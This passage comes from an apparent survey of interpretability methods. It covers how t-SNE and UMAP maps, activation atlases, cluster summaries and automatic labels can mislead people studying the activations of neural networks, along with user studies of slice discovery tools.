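UMAP, which the previous section met as a way to shrink vectors to 50 numbers before clustering, also builds a network of neighbours and looks for a layout that matches it. Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, describe its objective as a binary cross-entropy. If w is the strength of the link between two items in the data and v is its strength on the map, UMAP minimises

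−Σ [w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v)]

The w term pulls linked items together, and the other term pushes unlinked items apart. Each pair counts separately, so the map strengths don't need to add up to 1 as they do in t-SNE.

According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main practical difference is that UMAP attracts neighbours more strongly than t-SNE, which gives tighter clusters. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as single countries within the topic of countries. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that changing the strength of the exaggeration in t-SNE gives a range of maps that includes UMAP's. How compact the islands look therefore depends partly on the software's settings.

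### The activation atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) introduced the activation atlas, which replaces the dots on such a map with pictures. Shan Carter and colleagues recorded a million activation vectors from GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, taking each from a random patch of a different ImageNet photograph, away from the edges. They used UMAP to place the vectors on a plane, drew a grid over it, and averaged the original vectors, each hundreds of numbers long, within each cell.

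An average is still a list of numbers, so the atlas shows an image that the network would represent in a similar way. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to maximise

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

where v is the cell's average and h is the vector that the image produces. This is the dot product of h and v multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between them, so an image scores well only if its vector points in nearly the same direction as the average.

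Each cell also carries the name of the class it supports most. The label comes from an attribution, which estimates how much the activation vector h raised the logit of class c (the network's score for that class before it converts scores to probabilities):

attribution to c = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as each neuron's activation increases. Suppose h is (2, 1), and the logit rises by 3 per unit of the first neuron and falls by 1 per unit of the second. The attribution is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1, or 5. The atlas averages these attributions over the vectors in a cell. The calculation is straightforward in the last layer before the logits, where the relationship is linear, but it is an approximation in earlier layers. In the earliest layers, the averages are so small that the labels are fairly arbitrary.

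In a middle layer, the atlas runs from animal heads through fur and legs to bare ground, then to beaches and open water. Elsewhere it has regions for text, people and fruit. The class labels do not describe these pictures. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so cells that show people have labels such as "hammer" and "bow tie". A region that looks like windows supports "streetcar" more than "fireboat", so a user who reads only the top label would miss that the region also helps the model recognise fireboats.

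Carter and colleagues used the atlas to predict the classifier's mistakes. They compared two classes at a time, placing activations from left to right by which class each activation supported more. In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image on the shark side resembled both the red stitching of a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier changed its answer to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed the answer to "baseball".

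The researchers then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the class it was meant to disrupt. The patches changed the model's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images, and in about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that it wasn't working merely by covering the original object.

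This is better evidence than a convincing picture, because people used the map to make predictions and the classifier then behaved as predicted. However, the researchers selected the patches, tested only one model and say that many comparisons and images in the atlas yield no effective patch. They also didn't compare predictions made from the atlas with guesses made without it. Pasting in a baseball also changes much more than one group of activations. The result therefore supports a few readings of the atlas but doesn't establish whether its cells match the distinctions that the network uses.

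The article describes other limits of the method. An atlas shows only the activations that the sampled images trigger, although 100,000 vectors were often enough. The projection's settings can change the result considerably, and a badly chosen grid can average away important features. A user can follow a path on the map from one piece of fruit to many, but nobody knows what that path looks like in the full activation space. The same feature can appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, and atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare.

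Carter and colleagues also tried replacing the grid with clustering algorithms, including k-means. A k-means centroid is guaranteed to be near a cluster of activations, whereas a grid cell averages whatever activations the projection places in it, and that average may not match any of them. But the team thought the images made from centroids looked worse and were less interpretable, so they kept the grid, which also lets users zoom in without losing their place. This judgement about coherence doesn't show which grouping is more faithful to the network.

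### What a map can invent or hide

The distance between two clusters on a t-SNE or UMAP map does not reliably reflect the distance between the groups in the data. Items that lie between groups can also be drawn inside one of them. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genes of 3,450 people from 26 populations and warn that someone whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, a picture that a network represents as half dog and half cat could appear among the dogs, and the map would then separate dogs from cats more cleanly than the network does.

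A two-dimensional map can break continuous change into pieces. In the same review, a map of 20,300 cells from growing brain tissue should have shown gradual development over about 120 days, but UMAP split it into separate clusters, and t-SNE did so even more. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, showed that t-SNE can fail even on points along a line in three dimensions. With the default settings, the random start tangled parts of the line together, and the later steps couldn't untangle them.

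Other errors come from chance. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP on 31 data sets with its default settings, up to 1,000 times each. On some data sets, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On others the maps hardly changed, but a consistent map can still be wrong. When the researchers ran UMAP on points from a single three-dimensional bell-shaped cloud, which has no clusters, the maps were almost identical in every run but showed dense and sparse patches that were not real.

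### Strong and weak clusters with the same map

A t-SNE map with perfectly separated islands can come from data whose clusters are barely separated at all. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove this using a property of the first formula: adding the same constant, C, to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. For a squared distance d²,

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

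The factor containing C appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities are therefore the same as before for every σ, and a given perplexity still corresponds to the same σ. The later steps depend only on these probabilities.

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 show how much this can conceal. Here are the distances from the number 1 before and after adding 1,000 to every squared distance:

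| To | Squared distance | Distance | Squared distance + 1,000 | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1,001 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1,004 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 81 | 9 | 1,081 | 32.9 |
| 11 | 100 | 10 | 1,100 | 33.2 |
| 12 | 121 | 11 | 1,121 | 33.5 |

The silhouette score of the number 1 falls from 0.85 to 0.05, but t-SNE produces the same maps from both sets of distances. Six points on a line cannot have the new distances, but six points in a space with more dimensions can, for example if each point also moves the same distance along its own new axis. In a layer of a network, this would correspond to activity unique to each input. Discarding such activity can be useful when it is only noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, but readers cannot tell from the map how much was discarded.

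A general theorem about t-SNE covers any data set divided into clusters of at least two items, provided its silhouette score is well defined. For any fraction ε between 0 and 1, another data set exists that has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity, but whose average silhouette score is ε times the original. One such data set, built from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, produced a map practically indistinguishable from the map of the original data.

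The impostor dataset keeps the distances between items in the same order, so each item has the same nearest neighbours as in the original. In this case the map makes a weak grouping look stronger than it is, but the items it groups do belong together.

Nearly identical data can also produce very different maps. Multiplying all distances by a constant leaves a t-SNE map unchanged too, because σ adjusts in proportion. Shrinking all distances and then adding a constant can therefore make the items in any data set almost equally far apart without changing its maps. So any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of items can come from two data sets with nearly identical distances. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points, where differences of about 1% gave strikingly different maps. UMAP was similarly unstable. This matters for activations because distances between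 high-dimensional vectors are often nearly equal.

Many users run PCA first, so the maps are no longer exactly equal. In experiments with two clusters in 100 dimensions, however, clusters of very different strength still produced similar maps.

### Added points and outliers

Adding a single point to a dataset can erase its clusters from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the map no longer showed two separate clusters.

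This happens because, in high-dimensional space, 400 points can all be at a distance of 1 from one another while their average is only about 0.71 from each of them. A point added at the average is therefore the nearest neighbour of every other point, and it takes probability away from the members of each point's own cluster. At a perplexity of 1, it takes all of that probability. The paper proves that, at this setting, one added point can make a data set with a silhouette score of 0.42 and a data set with no clusters produce the same maps.

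The damage persisted at ordinary perplexities. The researchers took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, represented by vectors from the language model RoBERTa, and added 220 points designed to link different groups. This halved the silhouette score of the topics on the map. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could still distort its clusters. A user who sees no separate groups on a map therefore cannot conclude that the data have none, although these points were designed to distort the map and an ordinary sample of activations may contain nothing like them.

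t-SNE has the opposite problem with outliers, which it draws too close to the other points. An item's probabilities add up to 1 however isolated it is, so its total in the combined table is at least 1/(2n). If its dot were very far from all the others, the corresponding total on the map would be almost zero, and the attraction would pull the dot back in. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points. They prove that on a t-SNE map with many points this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, even if it was a million in the data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2.

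In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, PCA kept most of the 50 fraudsters apart from the other users, while t-SNE mixed them in. When the researchers added 1,100 outliers to the BBC articles, the t-SNE map still showed neat topic clusters, although a third of its points belonged to no topic. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside the clusters. On a map of activations, unusual inputs that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned can therefore look like ordinary members of a group.

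### When t-SNE recovers real clusters

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) prove in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that, if the data meet certain conditions, t-SNE with early exaggeration will show every cluster with high probability. Any two members of a cluster are then at most half as far from each other on the map as either is from any item outside it.

The conditions compare distances within clusters to distances between them. Let b be a typical squared distance within a cluster, and let γ be a number that measures how much these distances vary:

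- Within a cluster, no squared distance is below b / (1 + γ), and each item has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Between two clusters, every squared distance is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger b.
- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of items.

These conditions can hold even when the gap is tiny. For example, with 10,000 items, b = 1 and γ = 0.001, squared distances within a cluster may lie between 0.999 and 1, and those between clusters need only reach about 1.009. The guarantee would still apply, even though the silhouette score could be as low as 0.005. "Well-separated" here means that the gap is large compared with the variation in distances inside the clusters.

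The two results are compatible. Data meeting the conditions will give a map with islands, as Arora and colleagues show, but Bergam and colleagues show that such a map may come from data with a silhouette score near zero. The impostor data sets can even meet the conditions for the guarantee. If all clusters have the same b, adding a constant to every squared distance reduces γ by at least as much as it reduces the relative gap, so data that met the conditions still meet them.

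Linderman and Steinerberger make the connection more direct by stating their assumption in terms of the probabilities pᵢⱼ instead of the distances. They prove that during early exaggeration each cluster shrinks rapidly to a small ball, whose size depends on how much probability links its members to other clusters. Since adding a constant changes none of these probabilities, the guarantee is the same for strongly and weakly separated versions of the same data. They also argue that the number of islands on a suitably tuned map equals the number of clusters in the data, but this assumes that the data are clustered, which is usually what someone exploring an unfamiliar layer is trying to find out.

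The single harmful point doesn't contradict the guarantee either, because one such point is enough to put the data outside the theorem. The conditions apply to every pair of items, and a point at the centre is too close to all the clusters to belong to any one of them and too small to count as its own cluster.

The guarantees are also limited in practice because they cover only the early exaggeration phase, and with unusual settings, as Li and Mossel (2026) point out in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*. The proofs multiply the probabilities by a factor that grows with the number of items, whereas standard software multiplies them by 12. Linderman and Steinerberger calculate that the usual settings satisfy their assumptions up to roughly 20,000 items, far fewer than the million in an activation atlas. In Li and Mossel's experiments, the map also changed substantially after early exaggeration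 ended.

Li and Mossel prove that the map that best meets t-SNE's objective can be useless. If more than three items are all equally far apart, the optimal two-dimensional map puts them all at the same point. For many random points on a high-dimensional sphere, with σ fixed, the optimal map puts nearly all of them in a tiny ball. Actual runs usually stop at some other arrangement, which may be part of why t-SNE works.

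### Limits that apply to every flat map

A better algorithm could avoid some of these faults, but no algorithm can preserve every set of neighbours on a plane. Suppose one image produces an activation vector close to those of 20 other images, which are not close to one another. On a plane, at most five points can be closer than some distance r to a given point while staying at least r apart from one another. The map therefore has to place some of the 20 images too far from the first or too close to one another.

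In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove a much more general version. They represent data as a network that links each pair of neighbours, and require a map to place linked items less than r apart and all others at least αr apart. For almost all possible networks, the number of dimensions required grows with the logarithm of the number of items, even in very flexible kinds of space and with α below 1, which allows some unlinked items to be closer together than some linked ones. In ordinary space with α = 1, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of items. Under those conditions, a typical network of 10,000 items would need at least 666 dimensions.

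"Typical" here means picked at random from all possible networks. In such a network, each item is linked to about half of the others, whereas t-SNE and UMAP use short neighbour lists. The researchers so also studied networks in which every item has the same small number of neighbours, and the required dimension still grew, though more slowly. Some networks, such as chains and rings, fit on a plane. The theorem doesn't establish which kind a particular layer produces, and activations that vary in only a few ways may produce networks that fit.

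Even when the data had pronounced clusters, the maps generally still got individual neighbours wrong. Snoeck and colleagues explain that their result is about which individual items are neighbours, whereas Arora and colleagues' is about whether whole clusters stay apart. A map can therefore separate the clusters correctly and still put the wrong items side by side within them. Anyone who clicks on a dot and treats the dots around it as the most similar inputs may be misled.

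### Checking a map

The easiest way to check a group is to make several maps with different random seeds, perplexities or numbers of neighbours. If the group appears in only one of them, it is probably an accident of that run. Maps of pure noise can also be stable, so Nylund and colleagues recommend changing the data slightly as well, by adding noise or leaving out some items. They rotate and scale the maps to line up and plot each item at its median position. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patterns without much loss of quality on standard measures. Larger amounts preserved the broad layout better but lost detail among close neighbours.

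The same researchers draw an ellipse around each dot to show how far it moves between runs, or display several maps side by side, evenly spaced from least to most similar to a reference map. They have not yet tested which display helps people most.

Changing the seed or perplexity cannot reveal how strong a cluster is, because Bergam and colleagues' theorem holds for every choice of both. To measure that, users have to return to the original vectors, where they can compare the distances within an island to the distances between it and the next island. In the example with the constant of 1,000, this check would distinguish a silhouette score of 0.85 from one of 0.05. Listing each item's distance to its nearest neighbour would also reveal outliers that the map had placed inside islands.

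De Bodt and colleagues suggest reporting the share of each item's nearest neighbours that the map preserves. They also advise against running a clustering algorithm on the two-dimensional positions, because the resulting clusters would reflect the map's distortions as well as the real structure. The same objection applies to the grid of an activation atlas. A low silhouette score in the original space suggests that a group may be weak, but it doesn't show that the network doesn't use the group.

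Another option is a linear view, in which each dot's position depends only on its own vector. The Grand Tour is an animated version that slowly rotates the cloud of points in its original space and plots the first two coordinates at each moment, so over time the viewer sees the cloud from every side.

*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) compares t-SNE and UMAP maps with a linear view of a small network learning to read handwritten digits. The network suddenly began to recognise the digit 1 in the 14th round of training and the digit 7 in the 21st. These changes were hard to spot on the t-SNE and UMAP maps because all the dots moved between rounds. In the linear view, the movement of the dots for those digits made the changes easy to see.

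The article also examined a clothing classifier that confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. t-SNE wrongly split up the classes. UMAP isolated the three classes but did not show whether the network confused two of them at a time or all three. A linear view placed the images in a triangle with one class at each corner. Most of the images with uncertain classifications lay along the edges, so the network usually confused only two classes. The researchers found this view partly by hand, and they knew which classes to look at.

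Linear views fail more predictably than t-SNE and UMAP. Projecting points straight onto a plane can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so a gap on the screen is at least as wide in the original space. Separate groups can still overlap, as they did in the PCA map of Wikipedia, and the view hides any spread in other directions. Searching for a good angle can also mislead, because when a layer has more neurons than there are items on display, some linear view can separate almost any two sets of items, even sets chosen at random. A user who finds a clear separation after a long search should check that the same view also separates new inputs.

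The clothing classifier's output had only ten numbers per image, but a rotation through all the dimensions of a layer with thousands of neurons would take far too long to watch. Li and Scheidegger therefore use UMAP to reduce each layer to 15 dimensions before running the Grand Tour. In one GoogLeNet layer with 40,768 numbers per image, UMAP's error fell sharply between two and four dimensions, fell slightly more up to eight, and then levelled off. The extra dimensions remove some of the distortion of a flat map, but UMAP's reduction is not linear, so a gap between groups in the 15 dimensions may be wider than the gap between the original activations.

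## How groups are summarised and named, and what people conclude from them

A map shows which items are near one another but not what they have in common, and few people will read a thousand members of a group to find out. They rely instead on an average, a typical member, a few examples, a list of words or a label, and these can give different impressions of the same group.

### Averages and typical members

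A centroid summarises a group well when its members are alike. But suppose an algorithm groups all four two-pixel pictures together, although two are brighter on the left and two on the right. Their centroid is (0.35, 0.35, 0.50, 0.39). No picture can produce these activations, because neuron A is active only when the left pixel is brighter and neuron B only when the right one is, but the centroid has both active.

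A tool can avoid impossible averages by showing a real member. It could pick the member nearest the centroid, or the medoid, which is the member with the smallest total distance to all the others:

| Picture | Brighter side | Distance from centroid | Total distance to other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.65 | 2.66 |
| 2 | Left | 0.62 | 2.60 |
| 3 | Right | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| 4 | Right | 0.58 | 2.61 |

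Picture 4 is nearest the centroid, while picture 2 is the medoid by a margin of 0.01. Either one would show the user accurately what half the group is like, but nothing about the other half. A grey picture, with both pixels at 0.5, is closer to the centroid than any of the four, at a distance of 0.51, even though the group contains nothing like it.

Centroids also work poorly for groups with irregular shapes. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped words by their activation vectors in BERT, a language model. They first tried assigning new words to the group with the nearest centroid, but the results were inaccurate, which they attributed to the groups' irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the groups' members did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data.

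### Top examples and random samples

Showing several members gives a better idea of the variety in a group, but the result depends on how the tool picks them. Suppose a group contains 1,000 photographs of dogs, 100 taken in snow and 900 taken indoors or on grass. The snow photographs look so alike that they all lie closest to the centre, so a tool that displays the 20 members nearest the centre will show only dogs in snow. The user will probably call the group "dogs in snow", which is wrong for 90% of it.

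A random sample of 20 would contain about two dogs in snow, so the user would be much less likely to make this mistake. But random samples can miss rare kinds of members. If 5% of the photographs showed wolves, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 35% of the time.

As a compromise, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking descriptions of learned features, ranks the texts that activate a feature by how strongly they activate it and shows two from each quarter of the ranking. If a tool ranked the dog photographs by distance from the centre and took five from each quarter, at least 15 of the 20 would show dogs without snow.

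Examples can also mislead when they are cropped. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that shows short snippets of text where a feature is active. The activation may depend on words outside the snippet, so a user who copies the snippet into the tool's test box may not get the same result.

### Word lists

Researchers often display groups of words as word clouds. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes an annotation platform where the size of each word in the cloud depends on how often it occurs in the data. Annotators can also read the sentences the words came from, look words up on Google and see automatic labels such as parts of speech.

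The sentences the words come from matter because a word list alone may not show what separates two groups. Dalvi and colleagues found two neighbouring groups of decimal numbers in BERT that looked much the same when listed. In context, the numbers in one group were percentages and those in the other were amounts of money.

### How people judged clusters in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues' study of BERT is a useful record of what happens when people read clusters one at a time, although the model is old by now. They took 250,000 sentences from news articles and kept about 210,000 word occurrences, because clustering more would have needed too much memory. They left out grammatical words such as "the" and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. They then used Ward's method to make 1,000 clusters in each layer.

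Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer and labelled those they judged meaningful. If a cluster had a sibling (the cluster next to it on the Ward tree), they also judged whether the two together would make a meaningful group.

They judged 243 clusters (87.1%) meaningful and 36 (12.9%) not. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%) would still be meaningful after merging with their siblings. People can therefore find both a fine grouping and a coarser one coherent, so their judgments don't determine how many groups there should be.

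A cluster counted as "meaningful" if its words were similar in meaning, grammar or spelling. This was a generous standard, since a set of words ending in "-est" would pass. The annotators did not judge random sets of words for comparison, so it is hard to know how many clusters would have passed by chance.

The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the adjusted Rand index. On whether a cluster was meaningful, observed agreement averaged 91.7% and kappa was 0.61. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 79%, which is high because most answers were "yes". The paper also compares each annotator with the final answer, which the team reached by resolving disagreements among the three annotators, so agreement between annotators may have been lower.

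Some clusters revealed associations that a user might want to investigate. One combined words for female relatives, such as "mothers" and "granny", with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny", even where the sentence didn't indicate the person's sex. Dalvi and colleagues argue that using such groupings in predictions would raise concerns about bias. But the cluster alone doesn't show that BERT uses the association to produce its outputs.

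### What a 90% match means

People can label only a few hundred clusters, so researchers also match clusters automatically with categories that linguists already use. Dalvi and colleagues count a cluster as aligned with a category if

(members of the cluster that belong to the category) / (all members of the cluster) ≥ 0.9

Of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's final layer, 30% aligned with a part of speech and 23% with a pattern of capital letters. Every other set of categories matched less than 10%. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, 50% of the clusters aligned with one of them.

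The formula measures how much of the cluster fits the category, but not how much of the category is in the cluster, so a label can be correct but too broad to be useful. For example, both groups of decimal numbers align with "cardinal number", which leaves out the difference between percentages and money. The threshold also allows up to 21 members of an average cluster, which had about 210, to fall outside the category.

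Another weakness is that the researchers used classifiers built on BERT to assign parts of speech and several other categories. If BERT represents a word misleadingly, the classifier and the clusters may be wrong in the same way and appear to agree.

Sajjad and colleagues applied the 90% threshold to seven language models. Averaged over all layers, the share of clusters that aligned with at least one category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R, a multilingual model. Part of the difference arises because multilingual models split words into shorter pieces, which produced many clusters of words that had only a string of letters in common. A model with a high match rate therefore may not organise language as a linguist would. It may not perform better either, since XLNet outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks but had a lower match rate.

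Clusters that match no single category can still make sense to people. Some combined places with related adjectives, and others contained several forms of verbs with similar meanings. Three categories combined were enough to describe most of these clusters. Automatic matching therefore underestimates coherence, while the generous standard in the BERT study may overestimate it.

### Student and machine labels for code

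Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, applied similar methods to three code models. They removed very common tokens, such as "int" and the semicolon, ran k-means with 350 clusters, and discarded very large clusters. As in the BERT study, the results therefore leave out some of the symbols that the models encounter most often.

Programming languages have strict grammars, so a parser could assign the reference categories by rule. With a 90% threshold, 328 of the 350 clusters in the last layer of CodeBERT aligned with a category, compared with 274 in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 96 in UniXcoder. But the 328 clusters in CodeBERT shared 36 categories, or about nine clusters per category, so most of these labels don't distinguish a cluster from several others.

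To get more specific labels, the researchers asked senior computer science undergraduates with Java experience to describe clusters, using lists of tokens and lines of code that contained them. The students annotated 500 clusters. The researchers then asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to label clusters. Their first prompts left out the lines of code, and GPT-4o labelled "<" as an opening bracket where the code used it to restrict a data type. Later prompts included the code, worked examples and rules for common ambiguities.

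An expert judged 95.8% of the resulting labels acceptable. The expert preferred GPT-4o's syntax label to the student's in 38.4% of cases, and its set of tags describing what the code does in 83.2%.

The comparison favoured GPT-4o in some ways. Only one expert judged the labels, and the questions identified which ones came from GPT-4o. GPT-4o had been prompted to give three to five tags per cluster, and the expert was told to prefer its tags if at least three were really good and better than the student's. The study is reasonable evidence that a language model with enough context can write usable labels, but weaker evidence that it writes better ones than people do.

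It also provides little evidence about how many clusters are meaningless. The researchers reduced 1,724 different labels to 43 standard tags, and 21 clusters were tagged "Unclear Behavioral Role". A short list of tags makes clusters easier to compare but can hide differences between clusters with the same tag.

### Checking automatic labels

Learned features are so numerous that people usually use a language model to describe them, and often another to score the descriptions. Kim and colleagues tested how well this works by asking three experts to check automatic descriptions of the 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder found in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. The experts estimated that between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained. They attributed most of the failures to features that had no coherent pattern to describe.

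Those percentages are rough because each expert gave a final verdict on only 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. One of the researchers made reference verdicts on 233 features with help from another language model. The researchers compared the results with these using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false verdicts. The experts' own verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

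Automatic scores were worse than experts at identifying features with no coherent pattern. When the researchers relied on the scores alone, they identified only 10% of these features and classed 58% of them as well explained. The experts, with help from their classifiers, identified between 67% and 87%. A feature with a fluent description and a good score may therefore have no single meaning.

Seeing a label first can also bias the person checking it. DECODE groups similar phrases from several automatic descriptions and displays the medoid phrase of each group. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". An expert read it before the examples, looked for text about missing things, found little and rejected the description. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided the description was right. The expert reversed two other verdicts in the same way. DECODE places the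 examples above the descriptions so that users can look for a pattern themselves first, but this expert read them in the opposite order.

Errors in labels can also affect the groups. *ConceptViz* arranges features by the meaning of their automatic descriptions, so a feature with a wrong description will appear among the wrong neighbours. One feature was described as "references to plants and plant-related topics", which placed it in an environmental region of the map. However, a text that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory. The user concluded that the feature responded mainly to the word "plant" but was also associated with botany.

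### From a group of errors to a conclusion

People often examine groups to draw conclusions about the model, such as when it is likely to fail. Slice discovery algorithms are designed to help with this by searching for slices, which are sets of inputs that have something in common and on which the model makes many errors. An engineer might look at a slice, conclude that the model misses stop signs in snow, and collect more photographs of snowy roads. That effort may be wasted if the conclusion is wrong.

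Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people reach correct conclusions. They trained an image model, ResNet-18, to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four sets of photographs from each of two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and four sets of randomly chosen errors as a baseline, making 60 sets in all.

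The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 sets without being told which method had produced them. A set was displayed as 20 photographs, with red borders around the ones in which the model had missed the object. For each set, participants described one group on which they thought the model performed badly, selected the photographs that matched their description and rated how difficult the set was to describe. Three people saw each set, for a total of 180 hypotheses.

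To check a hypothesis, the researchers needed more photographs that matched it. They ranked candidates with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, and then selected up to 40 matches by hand. They calculated

gap = accuracy on photographs of the object − accuracy on photographs that match the description

and counted the hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and left out the rest. Overall, 70 of the 136 were correct.

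| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photographs that matched the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Participants found both algorithms' sets easier to describe than random errors. But only Domino produced a statistically significant increase in correct hypotheses.

The two algorithms cluster different things. According to the paper's appendix, Domino uses vectors from CLIP, a separate model, along with the tested model's predictions and the correct answers. PlaneSpot uses the tested model's own last-hidden-layer activations and its confidence, so only PlaneSpot's result bears directly on the model's internals. When the researchers varied the required gap from 10 to 40 points, PlaneSpot was significantly better than random errors only at 30.

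A study this small could easily miss a modest benefit. It also cannot show that CLIP's vectors made Domino more successful, because the algorithms also form and rank their groups differently. Groups made from the model's own activations were as easy to describe as Domino's, but they did not reliably lead to more correct conclusions than randomly chosen errors did.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers checked the hypotheses. Only 37% of hypotheses were correct overall when they compared accuracy on the matching photographs with accuracy on all photographs of the object, but 68% were correct when they searched for matches in a different way. Domino ranked first and random errors ranked last in every check.

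### Why coherent groups misled people

Johnson and colleagues found no sign that a description that fits nearly every photograph in a set is more reliable than one that fits half of them. For the two algorithms' sets, the correlation between the number of matching photographs and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these sets. With about 85 hypotheses, the study cannot rule out a weak relationship, but its results do not support using coherence as a measure of correctness.

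The researchers suggest that the cause is the way algorithms select errors. Suppose a model misses the giraffe in 20% of a collection of 1,000 giraffe photographs, and also in 20% of the 200 photographs that show the giraffe behind a fence. An algorithm that looks for errors could return 20 of the fence photographs, including 16 in which the model missed the giraffe. All 20 match the description "giraffes behind fences", and the model is right on only 20% of them. But the model is right on 80% of all 200 fence photographs, the same rate as for giraffes in general, so it would be wrong to conclude that it does worse on giraffes behind fences.

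To catch this error, users can test the description on examples that the algorithm did not select. Several participants asked to see more than the 20 photographs, and one wanted to search for others to test a label. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools search for counterexamples, since examples similar to the ones already on the screen may only reinforce a mistaken idea. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that starts from a description the user supplies and searches for every matching example, so that the user can test the description.

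Participants also described the same groups differently. Two annotators compared the descriptions that three people had written for each of the algorithms' 40 sets. All three descriptions meant the same thing for only 25% of the sets, and all three differed for 30%. This count was lenient because two descriptions counted as the same if either annotator thought so. For one set, all three people wrote that the model struggled with broccoli on pizza, while for another they wrote three unrelated ideas. One person's label may therefore reflect that person's interpretation as much as the contents of the group.

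Recent work on slice discovery still relies heavily on coherence. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding sets with high error that are as coherent as possible. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures whether the members of each set come from the same known group of errors, and prioritises this over whether the set contains the whole group. This measure helps separate different kinds of failure, but a set can score perfectly while containing only an unrepresentative part of a group. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standard way to evaluate these methods, partly because people describe the same data differently.

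### Evidence on effort, time and accuracy

No study appears to have measured how grouping a network's activations affects people's cognitive load or the time they need. The closest evidence on accuracy is Johnson and colleagues' comparison of PlaneSpot with random errors. The difficulty ratings in that study also indirectly suggest that grouping reduces effort, although describing 20 photographs is a much smaller task than exploring a whole layer.

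Sharma and colleagues compared explanations with and without clusters. They trained CodeBERT to identify programming languages and used an attribution method to find the token that contributed most to each prediction. Three researchers then judged whether the token was enough to explain the prediction and whether seeing its cluster helped. The token was enough in 24.3% of cases. In another 37.0%, it was not enough but the cluster helped. For example, a cluster could show that "<" was part of the symbol that opens a block of PHP code rather than a less-than sign.

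The benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest. The three researchers already knew which language the model had predicted, and the cluster explanation they read came from a language model that had access to the language of the code. Their agreement on whether the cluster helped was moderate (kappa = 0.53). The study measured whether an explanation seemed helpful but did not test whether it helped anyone predict the model's behaviour more accurately or quickly.

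Other recent user studies do not isolate the effect of grouping. Twelve students rated *ConceptViz*'s map of feature clusters 4.5 out of 5 on average for helping them understand how features were distributed, but they had no ungrouped version for comparison. *NeuroViz* (2026) measured workload, using questions about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, but it compared whole programs for visualising neural networks.

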